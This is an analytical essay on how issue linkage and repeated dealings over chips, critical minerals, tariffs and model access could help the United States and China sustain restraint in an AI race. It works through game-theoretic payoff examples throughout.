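# Issue linkage and repeated interaction as supports for cooperation between states competing over AI

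## One-time decisions, repeated dealings and linked issues

Issue linkage is the practice of making conduct or concessions on one matter depend on conduct or concessions on another. Governments have tied trade to labour standards, for instance, and currency policy to trade. By the late 1970s, scholars of international relations were studying the practice as part of a larger question about how states cooperate when no higher authority enforces their promises. That question now also arises in the rivalry between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI). The two governments compete over the most capable AI systems while dealing with each other year after year over computer chips, critical minerals, tariffs and technical standards. If neither can trust the other to hold back on AI, those recurring dealings might give each a reason to hold back.

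In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) consider a race toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. They say the dangers of rushing include the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the AI itself, and instability between great powers that could end in conflict. A state that slows down to reduce these dangers may hand the lead to its rival.

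### A choice that comes once

In a simple example, two states, A and B, must each decide whether to hold back on a dangerous step in AI, such as training a far more powerful system before its developers know how to control it. Neither knows what the other will do. Each outcome gives each state a score, which is higher for outcomes the state likes better. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both press ahead, they share the danger and neither gains a lead, so each gets 1. If one presses ahead while the other holds back, the first gets 5 and the second gets 0.

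| | B holds back | B presses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A presses ahead** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 5 by pressing ahead. If B presses ahead, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by pressing ahead. So A does better by pressing ahead whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both therefore press ahead and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 if they had held back.

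Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the research organisation RAND in 1950, and Albert Tucker later named it. In the usual story, two suspects sit in separate rooms and each can stay silent or betray the other. Staying silent is called cooperating and corresponds to holding back, while betrayal is called defecting and corresponds to pressing ahead.

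Even if both states signed a promise to hold back beforehand, each would face the same payoffs and have the same reasons to break its word. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, attributes the difficulty to the fact that the players have no central authority to enforce the agreement and, in a game played only once, need not fear later retaliation. He also notes that in a single play, the order of the payoffs matters in theory but their size does not. If the 5 were 3.1 or 500, both states would still defect.

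Abraham and his colleagues would be the wrong way to put it.

*(Correction: the one-sentence paragraph just above is a drafting slip and should be deleted. The section continues here.)*

In Abraham and colleagues' AI version of the game, two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated path, once and at the same moment. The country that reaches AGI first gets A and the other gets a smaller benefit, B. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which stands for catastrophe. A country that stays on the baseline path while its rival accelerates has a chance x, less than one half, of arriving first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. As an invented example, if A is 100, B is 20, x is one quarter and c is 10, joint restraint is worth 60 to each country, joint acceleration 50, acceleration alone 70 and restraint alone 30, which is the same order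 as in the table. If c rises to 25, acceleration alone is worth only 55, so each country prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. Some writers call this situation a trust dilemma.

### The same choice again and again

If the two states face the same payoff table every year, with no fixed end, they are in a repeated game. Each can now respond to a breach, which it could not do before. If both follow a trigger strategy, each holds back until the other presses ahead, then presses ahead permanently from the following year.

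A state that thinks about breaking the agreement has to compare a gain now with losses later. The gain from breach, g, is 5 − 3 = 2. The loss from punishment, L, is what the state gives up in each later year, when it gets 1 instead of 3, so L is also 2. Governments usually care less about next year than about this one. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a state gives to the next period compared with the present one. A loss of L next year therefore counts as δL today, the same loss a year later counts as δ²L, and so on. The whole series adds up to

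δL + δ²L + δ³L + … = δL/(1 − δ).

The state keeps the agreement if the gain is no larger than this sum:

**g ≤ δL/(1 − δ)**

When g and L are both 2, the condition becomes 1 ≤ δ/(1 − δ), so δ must be at least 0.5. At a δ of 0.9, the future loss is 18 and the gain is 2, so the slack, the amount by which the loss exceeds the gain, is 16. At 0.4, the loss is only 1.33, and the agreement fails. The size of the prize, which is irrelevant in a single play, matters a good deal when play is repeated. If g rises from 2 to 20 while L stays at 2, δ must be at least 0.91.

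The threat behind the trigger strategy is credible because once each state expects the other to press ahead, pressing ahead is its best reply. But meeting the condition does not guarantee cooperation. Two states that expect each other to press ahead can both do so every year, and neither gains by changing course alone. The calculation also assumes that each side sees a breach before the next round.

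The threshold depends on the punishment. Under tit for tat, a state copies what its rival did in the previous year. A rival that breaches once and then returns to compliance gains 2 in the first year but gets 0 instead of 3 in the second. Deterring this breach requires a δ of at least two thirds.

Impatience lowers δ, but Oye observes that governments may also discount the future because the game could change and cut off the benefits. A state that values next year at 0.95 of this year, and sees a one-in-ten chance that the arrangement will have ended by then, has an effective δ of about 0.86. Oye suggests that leaders in their final term are likely to discount the future more heavily than leaders who expect to stay.

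### When the players know the last round

Suppose the two states know that they will play exactly ten rounds. Neither can punish a breach in the tenth round, because no round follows it, so both defect. In the ninth, each knows that the other will defect in the tenth whatever happens now, so neither gains by cooperating and both defect again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. By this argument, states in a long game with a known end act as they would in a one-time decision.

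According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, the game theorist Howard Raiffa ran informal experiments around 1950 in which neither "tutored" nor "untutored" subjects behaved as the backward-induction argument predicts. Philosophers have also asked whether players who had cooperated for several rounds would still expect defection. *Backward-Induction Arguments* defends the reasoning for ideally rational players but warns that it has limited implications for ordinary ones. Oye replies more practically that governments rarely know which round will be the last.

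That reply is weaker where a breach can itself end the game. Oye counts a situation as repeated only if the payoffs stay roughly the same from one round to the next. Military budgets roughly meet this condition, since a rise this year leaves both states with similar choices next year. A surprise attack that favours the attacker does not, because it changes what the victim can do afterwards. Abraham and colleagues place the arrival of AGI in the second group, describing it as a one-time event that ends the game. If they are right, a state about to take the decisive step does not need to know the date in advance. It only needs to recognise the step when it comes, and its rival then has no later round of the AI game in which to respond. Within that game L is therefore zero, and any positive gain is enough to break the agreement.

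### Tying one issue to another

The punishment could still come on a different issue. *The Politics of Linkage* (Stein, 1980) defines linkage as a state making its actions on one issue depend on another state's behaviour in a different area. Governments use linkage for two separate purposes, which Conconi (2018) distinguishes in *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues*, following the economist Giovanni Maggi.

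One purpose of linkage is to strike a bargain. In negotiation linkage, governments settle several issues together so that each can give way where it cares less. Suppose A would gain 6 and B would lose 2 from a concession by B, while B would gain 5 and A would lose 3 from a concession by A. Neither government would make its concession alone, but if they exchange concessions, each gains 3 overall. The Uruguay Round of trade talks, which created the World Trade Organization, worked partly in this way because members had to accept most of its agreements as a whole, including rules on investment and intellectual property as well as tariffs. Conconi notes that every added issue makes negotiation slower and more complex, which helps to explain why governments do not negotiate all issues together.

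Enforcement linkage works after an agreement is signed, by punishing a breach on one issue with action on another. In Oye's example, a government that holds large reserves of another country's currency suffers a one-time loss if that country devalues, and it cannot undo the loss. But because the two countries will go on trading, the government can threaten to answer a devaluation with trade restrictions, which would set the other country's immediate gain against years of lost trade. *Linkage Politics* formalizes the idea by extending the repeated prisoner's dilemma so that a defection on one issue can trigger punishment on others.

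Linking two issues can help states reach a deal without giving them a way to enforce it. Under a proposed exchange known as chips for safety, the United States would ease its controls on chip exports and China would make commitments on AI safety. If American firms delivered all the chips at once, Washington would have no further deliveries to withhold if China broke its commitments. If they delivered chips every quarter, Washington could stop the next delivery.

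### Tactical and substantive linkage

In *Why Collaborate?*, the political scientist Ernst Haas (1980) distinguishes two ways governments link issues, tactical and substantive, using terms from earlier work by Oye. In tactical linkage, a government joins unrelated issues to gain leverage. In substantive linkage, the parties come to believe that the issues affect each other and a goal they share, so it makes sense to manage them together. A threat to stop mineral exports unless a rival accepts limits on AI training would be tactical. An agreement that combined limits on training with a register of advanced chips could be substantive, if both governments accepted that nobody can check the limits without knowing where the chips are.

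Substantive linkage depends on knowledge that both sides accept, which can be hard to establish. Haas concedes that experts tend to disagree early in building an international arrangement, and that they fit their facts to the goals they favour. Agreement among scientists is not enough either. In their survey of his work in *Transformations in World Politics*, Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues (2005) stress his view that shared knowledge has no effect until governments acknowledge it. A tactical link requires no shared knowledge, only something that the other side wants or fears to lose, so it is likely to last only as long as that leverage does.

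Oye was hopeful about linkage because relations among states are "rarely limited to one single-play issue of overriding importance." Advanced AI may be such an issue, though the states competing over it will still have many other dealings with each other when they make the decision. Can repeated dealings on other issues sustain restraint on an issue that two states decide only once?

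## The case for linkage: how one issue can enforce restraint on another

In the 1970s, governments often proposed linking issues to put pressure on one another. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that in most of the highly publicised cases, countries with dominant bargaining or veto power on one issue seemed to be trying to extend that power to others. They drew on the economic theory of exchange to add a reason for linkage based on mutual interest. By trading concessions across issues, governments can reach agreements that would fail if each issue were negotiated separately.

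Whether any deal is possible can depend on which issues are under negotiation. The zone of possible agreement is the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. Suppose two states, A and B, consider a joint safety evaluation, in which they test AI models for dangerous abilities together. B would gain 3, but A would lose 1 by revealing more about its models, so A refuses. If B also offers a tariff cut, from which A gains 3 and B loses 1, each side gains 2 overall, which creates a zone of possible agreement.

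In *Negotiation arithmetic*, Sebenius (1983) studied such moves in a variety of international cases and concluded that adding an issue can also shrink or destroy the zone of possible agreement. If A now insists on another concession that is worth 3 to A but leaves B 8 worse off, the whole package gives A 5 and leaves B 6 worse off. No payment from A to B could make this attractive to both. Unless A drops the demand, the two states lose the whole deal, including the safety evaluation.

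A package that suits both governments when they sign it may still fail later. The more ambitious claim for linkage is that it can prevent breaches as well as create deals.

### The shadow of the future

Political scientists use "shadow of the future" to mean the effect of expected future dealings on what states do now. Oye lists it, along with the payoffs and the number of players, as one of three conditions that help explain when states cooperate. Cooperation usually becomes harder as the number of players rises, so an agreement between two states has an advantage over a worldwide treaty, although it may achieve less.

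Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), argue that the success of reciprocity depends on how issues are linked and on the institutions in which states negotiate. Tit-for-tat reciprocity is awkward when AI is the only issue, because a state whose rival has broken an agreement to hold back can answer in kind only by racing too, which increases the danger to both. If the two states also trade with each other, it can respond through trade instead, which is less dangerous.

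The folk theorem describes how much cooperation the prospect of future interaction can support. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin published a well-known version in 1986 for players who discount the future. Roughly, if a game has no known end and the players are patient enough, they can sustain any feasible set of average payoffs that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could hold it to. An arrangement is sustained when no player gains by departing from it alone.

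In the payoff table of the previous section, a state can always get at least 1 a year by pressing ahead. Joint restraint gives each state 3, so patient states can sustain it. They can also sustain a lopsided arrangement in which both hold back for three years out of four and only A presses ahead in the fourth. A averages 3.5 a year and B 2.25. The theorem therefore shows that restraint is possible, but not which of many possible outcomes two governments will reach.

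It also applies to patient players in general, while real governments have some particular degree of patience. For a given discount factor, a specific agreement may or may not meet the condition from the previous section, g ≤ δL/(1 − δ), under which the gain from breach is no larger than the discounted future loss. Economists call this condition an incentive constraint, and linkage matters because two agreements can share a single constraint.

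### Pooling the constraints

The idea comes from research on price competition. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, studied firms that face the same rivals in several markets, as airlines do on different routes. A firm that cuts its price on one route may meet retaliation on all of them. Bernheim and Whinston worked out when this threat helps firms keep prices high. High prices hurt customers, but the firms' problem has the same structure as the one two states face when they try to keep an agreement.

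*Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information* (Thomas, 1998) gives an example in which two firms with equal costs sell the same product. If both keep the price high, they split the profit. A firm that slightly undercuts its rival takes almost all the profit for one round, but a permanent price war then leaves both with nothing. The gain from undercutting and the loss in each later round are both half the profit, so high prices last only if the discount factor, δ, is at least 0.5. In a second market the discount factor is δ², as if the firms had to wait twice as long to respond. High prices last there only if δ² is at least 0.5, so δ must be at least 0.707.

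Now suppose that a price cut in either market starts a price war in both. The firms then need to satisfy only the sum of the two conditions, δ + δ² ≥ 1, which holds when δ is at least about 0.618. At a δ of 0.65, for instance, they can keep prices high in both markets, although they could not do so in the second market alone.

*Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation* (Spagnolo, 2001) applies this reasoning to agreements between states. In its model, two countries face several policy issues, each an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some issues have what Spagnolo calls slack enforcing power, which governments can use to support cooperation on other issues by linking them.

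Consider two states with a δ of 0.8. Since δ/(1 − δ) is then 4, a loss that recurs every year from next year onward counts as four times its yearly size. A state that breaches their AI agreement gains 10 but loses 2 a year to punishment. A state that breaches their trade agreement gains 3 but loses 4 a year.

| | Gain from breach (g) | Yearly loss (L) | Future loss (4 × L) | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
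| **AI agreement alone** | 10 | 2 | 8 | −2 |
| **Trade agreement alone** | 3 | 4 | 16 | 13 |
| **Both, linked** | 13 | 6 | 24 | 11 |

On its own, the AI agreement fails because a government would gain 10 by cheating and lose only 8 in future cooperation. The trade agreement holds easily because cheating would gain 3 and lose 16. If the two governments agree that a breach of either agreement will end cooperation on both, a government that wants to cheat on AI will expect to lose trade cooperation too. It may as well cheat on trade at the same time, since the punishment will be no worse. Cheating on both would gain it 10 + 3 = 13 but lose it 8 + 16 = 24 in future cooperation, so it keeps both agreements.

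Linkage also reduces the patience that the AI agreement requires, lowering the minimum δ from 0.83 for the agreement alone to about 0.68 for the linked pair.

This calculation assumes that the states can still punish each other over AI after a breach. If the AI decision comes only once, L for AI is zero, and the only future loss is the 16 from trade. That still exceeds the combined gain from breach, 13, so the agreement holds. Trade can thus enforce restraint on a one-time decision, as long as the trade relationship continues afterwards and the state that kept its word can still withdraw from it. If the AI prize were much larger, the gain from breach would exceed the loss and the agreement would fail.

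There is evidence that the mechanism operates outside the model, at least among firms. *Estimating the Strategic Effect of Multi-Market Contact* (Eizenberg, Shilian and Blanga, 2023) reviews earlier research and reports that most studies find weaker competition where the same firms meet in several markets, in industries that include airlines, banking, cement and mobile phones. The paper's own estimate is small. If two leading Israeli food companies that compete in both packaged hummus and instant coffee pooled their constraints across the two products, their profits and average prices could rise by less than one percentage point. Smaller competitors limited what the two companies could do, and neither product gave one company an advantage that offset the other's advantage in the second product. The size of the effect evidently depends a good deal on which markets the firms share.

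### What an issue needs in order to help

Trade helps in the example because the future loss from breaching the trade agreement is larger than the gain. Suppose the states instead link the AI agreement to one with a gain from breach of 20 and a yearly loss of 4. This second agreement also fails alone, since the gain of 20 exceeds the future loss of 16. Linking the two doesn't help, because the combined gain of 30 still exceeds the combined future loss of 24. Each agreement has a ratio of gain to yearly loss of 5 to 1, so the pair has that ratio too, and the states must be as patient to sustain both as to sustain either alone. Adding ten more agreements with the same ratio would not change how patient they must be.

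With perfect information, two rivals gain nothing by adding issues that are as hard to enforce as the one they are worried about. Bernheim and Whinston proved a version of this for identical markets and called it an irrelevance result. According to Thomas, the result holds when firms have perfect information, and later research found that linking identical markets can help when they do not. In other settings, uncertainty can undermine linkage, because a state may mistake bad luck for a breach.

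The constraint also has to hold for each government separately. Suppose A would lose 4 a year from a breakdown in trade and B would lose only 0.5. B's future loss on both issues is then 4 × 2.5 = 10, which is less than its combined gain of 13, so B is not restrained, however much slack A has. Policymakers in the United States or China who want to use trade to enforce an AI agreement therefore have to ask what the other country would lose.

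A failed link can also do damage. At a δ of 0.6, a loss that recurs every year counts for 1.5 times its yearly size. The trade agreement still holds alone, since the gain from cheating (3) is less than the loss that follows (6), but the linked pair fails because the gain rises to 13 and the loss only to 9. If the two governments link the agreements anyway, each will want to cheat on both, and they will lose trade cooperation they could have kept.

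*Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies* (Limão 2002) proves that in its model the option to link never makes states worse off, because they can still sustain anything they could sustain without linkage. This is consistent with the example, where governments that judged their situation correctly at a δ of 0.6 would keep the trade agreement and not stake it on AI. Linkage becomes dangerous when governments misjudge how much slack there is.

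### Punishing everywhere

The arithmetic assumes that each state will respond to a breach on AI by ending cooperation on trade as well. If a government expects its rival to respond only on AI, it expects to gain 10 and lose 8 from a breach, and the link has no effect.

The threatened breakdown in cooperation also has to last long enough to deter a breach. If the two states returned to full cooperation after three years without it on either issue, a government with a δ of 0.8 would lose about 11.7 in present value, less than the 13 it gains from breaching both agreements. After four years, it would lose about 14.2. The link therefore deters such a breach only if governments expect the breakdown to last at least four years.

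The threat to punish on both issues may be hard to believe, because the state that punishes gives up its own benefits from trade. After a breach, both governments would do better to resume cooperation. Limão acknowledges that states might not carry out the threat. He expects that allowing for renegotiation would reduce the cooperation states can achieve both with and without linkage, but would not change how the two compare. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful about the method as a whole, and remark in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* that trigger strategies might not be easy to apply between states.

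### When slack has a price

In the example, each state either keeps the trade agreement or breaks it, and the unused slack of 13 can help enforce restraint on AI without reducing trade cooperation. In real trade agreements, governments can cut tariffs a little or a lot, and deeper cuts usually make cheating more tempting. If they have already cut tariffs as far as the threat of retaliation allows, no slack remains.

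States can create slack by accepting a shallower trade agreement. Suppose a state gains 15 by breaching a deep agreement and then loses 4 a year. At a δ of 0.8, the agreement holds on its own with a slack of only 1, which does not cover the AI agreement's shortfall of 2. If a state instead gains 9 by breaching a shallower agreement and then loses 3 a year, the slack is 3, which is enough to support the AI agreement. Each state gives up 1 a year in trade benefits and gains 2 a year from restraint on AI.

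Limão calls this a reallocation of enforcement. He studies two countries that negotiate over tariffs and over taxes on polluting production. If the value of each policy to a government does not depend on the other, and tariffs are easier to enforce, linkage raises pollution taxes but also raises tariffs. This can happen even when free trade would hold without linkage. When tariffs start at zero, a small tariff does very little harm, and allowing it frees some enforcement power for pollution taxes that are still too low. Limão also cites a laboratory experiment by Phillips and Mason in which linking two markets raised cooperation in one and reduced it in the other.

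The states as a whole gain from such a reallocation, but some people in them lose. In Limão's model, for example, consumers lose because they pay more for imported goods. Losers whom the government cannot compensate may have enough political influence to block the link. An AI agreement that depended on a shallower trade agreement could meet the same opposition.

### Substitutes and complements

So far the example has assumed that a government's gains and losses on AI and trade add up independently. But success on one issue may change how much the government values success on the other. The two issues are substitutes, in Spagnolo's sense, if success on one makes further success on the other less valuable, and complements if it makes it more valuable.

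Suppose a government values AI and trade mainly as routes to national prosperity, and each extra gain matters less as the country grows richer. Cheating on both might then be worth 11 instead of 13, because the second gain adds less than it would alone. Losing cooperation on both might do 7 a year in harm instead of 6, because neither issue can make up for the loss on the other. The future loss is now 28 and the slack is 17, compared with 11 before. Linkage has therefore increased total enforcement power as well as moving it from one issue to another.

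With complements, the numbers move in the opposite direction. Cheating on both issues might gain a state 16, and losing both might reduce its payoff by only 5 a year, which leaves a slack of 4. Chips and AI could be complements, because a state that cheats on a chip agreement may obtain more computing power, which makes cheating on an AI agreement more rewarding. Two closely related issues may therefore be harder to enforce together than two unrelated ones, even though they look natural to combine.

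Spagnolo's conclusion about complements changed as he revised his work. The summary of an earlier version, Spagnolo (1999), in *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, says that linkage adds enforcement power when issues are substitutes and has the opposite effect when they are complements. The 2001 version points out that a government can cheat on two complementary issues at once whether or not an agreement links them. Linkage therefore does no harm, because states have to deter this double breach anyway. Spagnolo concludes that one "grand international agreement" covering all issues is best in his basic model, whether the issues are separate, substitutes or complements. The model leaves out the costs of negotiating and administering such an agreement. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage* notes that Tollison and Willett and Sebenius both emphasised those costs.

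Even within the model, separate agreements can work better than a single one if linkage would prevent governments from delegating complementary issues to separate agencies, and the issues have similar amounts of slack. Such agencies would decide independently, as many central banks do on monetary policy. If they cannot coordinate a double breach, the gain from breach in the example falls from 16 to at most 10. If governments can combine delegation with linkage, delegation reduces this gain while linkage keeps the punishment severe.

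Limão and Spagnolo both find that linkage can create extra enforcement power, but Limão finds this when policies are strategic complements and Spagnolo when issues are substitutes. Their terms differ because Limão measures the level of each policy, while Spagnolo measures how well the government does on each issue. In Limão's model, tariffs and pollution taxes are complements when a higher tariff makes a higher pollution tax more worthwhile. A cheating government raises its tariff but lowers its pollution tax. Once it has raised the tariff, lowering the tax brings it less benefit, so it gains less from breaching both commitments together than from two separate breaches.

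When the policies are complements in Limão's sense, states can lower tariffs and raise pollution taxes without sacrificing one for the other. His conditions are fairly demanding. The pollution has to cross borders, governments have to care a good deal about it, and industries that compete with imports cannot be too powerful. He suggests that linkage is unlikely to create enforcement power for poor countries that give pollution a low weight. Whether AI and trade meet comparable conditions would depend on how each government values them together, which cannot be inferred from how much is at stake in either one alone.

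### Swapping issues that favour different sides

Some issues offer no joint gain from cooperation. Oye calls a situation deadlock when at least one state prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation. If B believes it would do well in an AI race, it may prefer a race to joint restraint. In that case, B will not keep an agreement on AI alone, however patient it is.

Linkage can overcome this if the states have a second issue on which their positions are reversed. Suppose that, compared with a race, joint restraint on AI is worth 5 a year to A but leaves B worse off by 1 a year. Cheating would gain A 2 and B 3. An agreement on access to chips is worth 5 a year to B but leaves A worse off by 1 a year, and cheating on it would gain A 3 and B 2. Neither agreement can survive alone, because one government would be better off without it. If the two are linked, each state would gain 5 by breaking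 both, but would then lose 5 − 1 = 4 a year. At a δ of 0.8 the future loss is 16, which exceeds the gain, so both states keep both agreements.

Limão describes a 1994 model by Cesar and de Zeeuw in which each of two players values cooperation on a different issue, and neither issue can sustain any cooperation until the players link them. Limão cautions that the result depends on there being no cooperation without linkage. If the states can already cooperate to some extent on one issue, as they almost certainly can on trade, linking it to an unrelated issue may reduce cooperation on one in return for more on the other. Spagnolo also finds that countries with different priorities can exchange cooperation on some issues for cooperation on others, and in his model this adds to the benefits of sharing slack.

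*How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) offers some related support. It models repeated decisions in organisations where a proposal passes unless a member vetoes it, and compares the model with records of the Antarctic Treaty System. In the model, a member that dislikes a proposal lets it pass if the immediate gain from a veto is no larger than the discounted loss of future cooperation. A state deciding whether to breach an agreement faces the same comparison.

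In one version, two members take turns making proposals. Each proposal benefits the proposer, and the other member loses the same amount unless it uses its veto, which loses it 0.5. If only the present mattered, a member would accept a loss of up to 0.5. But a member that accepts now can make its own demand in the next round, and at a δ of 0.8, the prospect of future turns raises that limit to 0.9. The members are exchanging favours over time, within a single series of proposals. Van Elteren and Kleshnina mention linkage across issues only as a finding of earlier research and do not model it, so their result supports the logic of returning a favour later but does not test trading favours across issues.

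The threat also has a weakness in their model. If a member vetoes a proposal or makes an unexpected one, both are supposed to pass only empty proposals from then on, which benefit nobody. But the next proposer could offer something modest that imposes a loss of less than 0.5 on the other member. The other member would accept it, and the proposer would gain by abandoning the punishment. The threat becomes credible again if the rules allow only the original demand or an empty proposal. Two governments that had suspended trade after an AI breach could face a similar temptation to agree on a few small tariff cuts. If a government foresaw those cuts, it would expect to lose less by committing the breach.

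## What could be tied to an AI agreement: chips, minerals, tariffs and standards

The United States and its allies control most of the supply of advanced AI chips. China controls most of the supply of rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. The United States and China can also impose tariffs on each other's goods, restrict access to their AI models and reject each other's technical standards. Any of these could serve as a penalty for breaking an AI agreement or a reward for keeping one, but they would not all work equally well.

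*The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay by Charlie Andrade in China Focus, applies to the two countries three conditions for economic leverage proposed by the political scientist William Norris. The state applying pressure must need the trade less than its target does, the target must be unable to buy the same thing elsewhere at a similar price, and the demand must be small enough for the target to accept. For an AI agreement, it also matters how soon a state can respond to a breach and whether it can reverse that response, since a permanent penalty gives the other side no reason to return to compliance.

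| | Who can withhold it | Speed | Cost to the withholder | Reversible? | What weakens the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips and chipmaking tools** | United States and allies | Sales stop at once, but delivered chips keep working | Lost sales | A ban is, a delivery is not | Chinese chips, smuggling, rented computing |
| **Critical minerals** | Mainly China | Months, as stocks run down | Lost sales and customers | Yes | New mines and refineries |
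| **Tariffs and farm purchases** | Both | Days or weeks | Higher prices at home | Yes | Trade through third countries |
| **Access to leading models** | Both | At once for models on the owner's servers | Lost revenue and influence | Not for downloaded models | Rival models, copying |
| **Technical standards** | Both | Slow | Smaller markets for its firms | At a rising cost | Rival standards |

### Chips and chipmaking tools

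The United States cannot cut off China's supply of advanced chips on its own. Together with its allies in Europe and Asia, it contributed more than 90 per cent of the value of the semiconductor supply chain, according to O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*. The Taiwanese company TSMC made 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML was the only producer of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines needed to make them.

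The US government can quickly block or allow foreign sales of chips that American companies design. It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. American companies bear much of the cost when sales are blocked. Andrade notes that Intel, Broadcom, Qualcomm and Marvell all earned more in China than in the United States, although they also sell many chips that have little to do with advanced AI.

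Some concessions are much safer than others because an export ban stops only future deliveries. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, says that Chinese contacts at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai presented access to TSMC as a more achievable request than access to EUV machines. TSMC could stop filling Chinese orders in any month, but an EUV machine in a Chinese factory could keep making chips after a breach, at least until it needed foreign parts or servicing. Rented computing is even easier to withdraw, because the chips never leave the owner's data centre.

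Substitutes are already weakening the threat. Practitioners told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading ones, but Huawei compensates by linking as many as 8,192 of them into one system. Chinese developers have also trained their most advanced models largely on Nvidia chips in other countries. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips still reached China.

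For now, though, there is a shortage. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that companies such as Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans after new American rules in November 2026 restricted access to overseas data centres as well as chips.

Leverage is worth less today if it will expire. Graylin and colleagues cite congressional projections that China will produce chips equivalent to Nvidia's H200 in 2028. At a discount factor of 0.8, a penalty of 4 a year has a present value of 16 if it continues indefinitely, but less than 6 if it stops having an effect after two years.

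Some writers conclude that the United States should sell more chips to keep China dependent on them. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, count the leverage from global dependence on American technology among the benefits of selling. Beijing seems to be aware of this leverage. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that it approved the first H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent case by case, and that most of the chips Washington had licensed for each company had to stay outside the mainland. A government that limits purchases in this way is less exposed to a later ban.

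Washington can offer to lift a control that is already in force, but it cannot threaten to impose it. Once the control is lifted and China has something to lose, the threat to restore it becomes useful.

### Critical minerals

China's position in minerals is the reverse, because it has suspended some of its controls and can threaten to restore them. Andrade puts China's share of global rare earth supply at roughly 70 per cent. China introduced export controls on certain rare earths in April 2025 and widened them sharply that October. In November 2026 it extended the waivers on part of these controls by two months (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026).

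If the waivers lapse, the controls return automatically. Alternet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026) warned that this could halt production of goods ranging from smartphones to F-35 fighter jets. Manufacturers with stockpiles could keep producing for a while, but few could replace a major supplier within weeks.

China can restore mineral exports as easily as it stops them, so export controls suit a penalty for a breach that may later end. But China loses sales while the controls last, and every use of the threat gives other countries a reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere. Those projects take years, so the threat is strong in the short run and probably weaker in the long run. Electronics and machinery depend on these minerals, so the minerals also matter to the AI race itself, though far less directly than chips do.

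### Tariffs and farm purchases

Either government can raise or lower tariffs within weeks. Farm purchases are roughly as flexible, since a buyer can increase or cut them each season. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that China was meeting its commitment to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans but falling short on other farm products. Such purchases are easy to count, and a missed shipment this season is weak evidence of what will happen in the next.

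Tariffs are a weaker threat than the value of trade might suggest. Consumers and companies in the country imposing them pay part of the cost, and exporters can send goods through other countries. Andrade cites research showing that China's share of direct American imports fell by eight percentage points between 2017 and 2024, while total imports kept rising as companies turned to suppliers in Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan. A new tariff therefore costs China less than the value of the direct trade it stops.

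Tariffs may also matter less to Beijing than they once did. Several people in Shanghai told Graylin and colleagues that export controls and blacklists had replaced tariffs as the main grievance. Their most frequent request was for Washington to remove Chinese companies from its blacklists. Washington could remove a few companies and relist them if China broke the agreement, although sceptics object that removal gives China real capability in return for goodwill.

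### Access to leading models

A developer can immediately end a customer's access to a model that runs on the developer's own servers. But once the developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, anyone can download a copy, and nobody can recall it. A government can therefore withhold future open-weight models but not those already released.

The United States has more control over its models than it did a few years ago. *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a de facto licensing regime in which officials use export controls to decide which models the public may use, which only approved users may use, and which nobody may use. But the threat to cut off Chinese users has little force, because OpenAI already excludes them and they have good alternatives. In August 2026, Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3 ranked third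 on one index, behind two of Anthropic's Claude models, according to *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (Chatham House, 2026).

China could withhold models too. Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download the companies' models. Chatham House notes that restrictions would make Chinese models less attractive abroad. Restrictions could also reduce Chinese developers' revenue, a growing share of which comes from overseas customers.

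### Why chips and models change the race itself

A state that eases tariffs or buys soybeans makes its rival a little richer, and the rival may spend some of that money on AI. Handing over chips helps the rival more directly, because chips are the main input to the race that the agreement is meant to restrain. Access to a leading model has a similar effect, since the rival can use the model in its own research or train another model on its answers, a technique called distillation.

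The effect can be large enough to turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma for China. In the earlier example from Abraham and colleagues' race model, with the higher loss from catastrophe, joint restraint is worth 60 to China and accelerating alone is worth 55. If extra chips cut a restrained United States' chance of arriving first from one in four to one in eight, accelerating alone would be worth 65 to China, more than joint restraint.

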